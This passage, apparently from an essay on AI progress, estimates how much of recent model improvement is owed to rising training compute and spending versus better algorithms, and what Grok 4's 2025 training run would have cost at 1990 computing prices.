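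If algorithms improve threefold a year, compute accounts for between 59% and 85% of the improvement, depending on whether the overlap is credited to algorithms or to compute. Ho and colleagues estimated a similar range, 60–95%, for earlier models. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Ho now guesses, compute's share before any adjustment falls to 41%. In every column, higher spending contributed more than three times as much as cheaper computing. The calculation leaves out the compute that companies use for experiments and for running models, so it probably understates what they gained from having more chips.

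These shares cover only recent growth, so they understate how much AI depends on the earlier fall in the price of computing. If compute per dollar improved by 40% a year from 1990, Grok 4's $500 million training run of 2025 would have cost about 130,000 times as much at 1990 prices, or $65 trillion, which is more than half of the world's annual output today.
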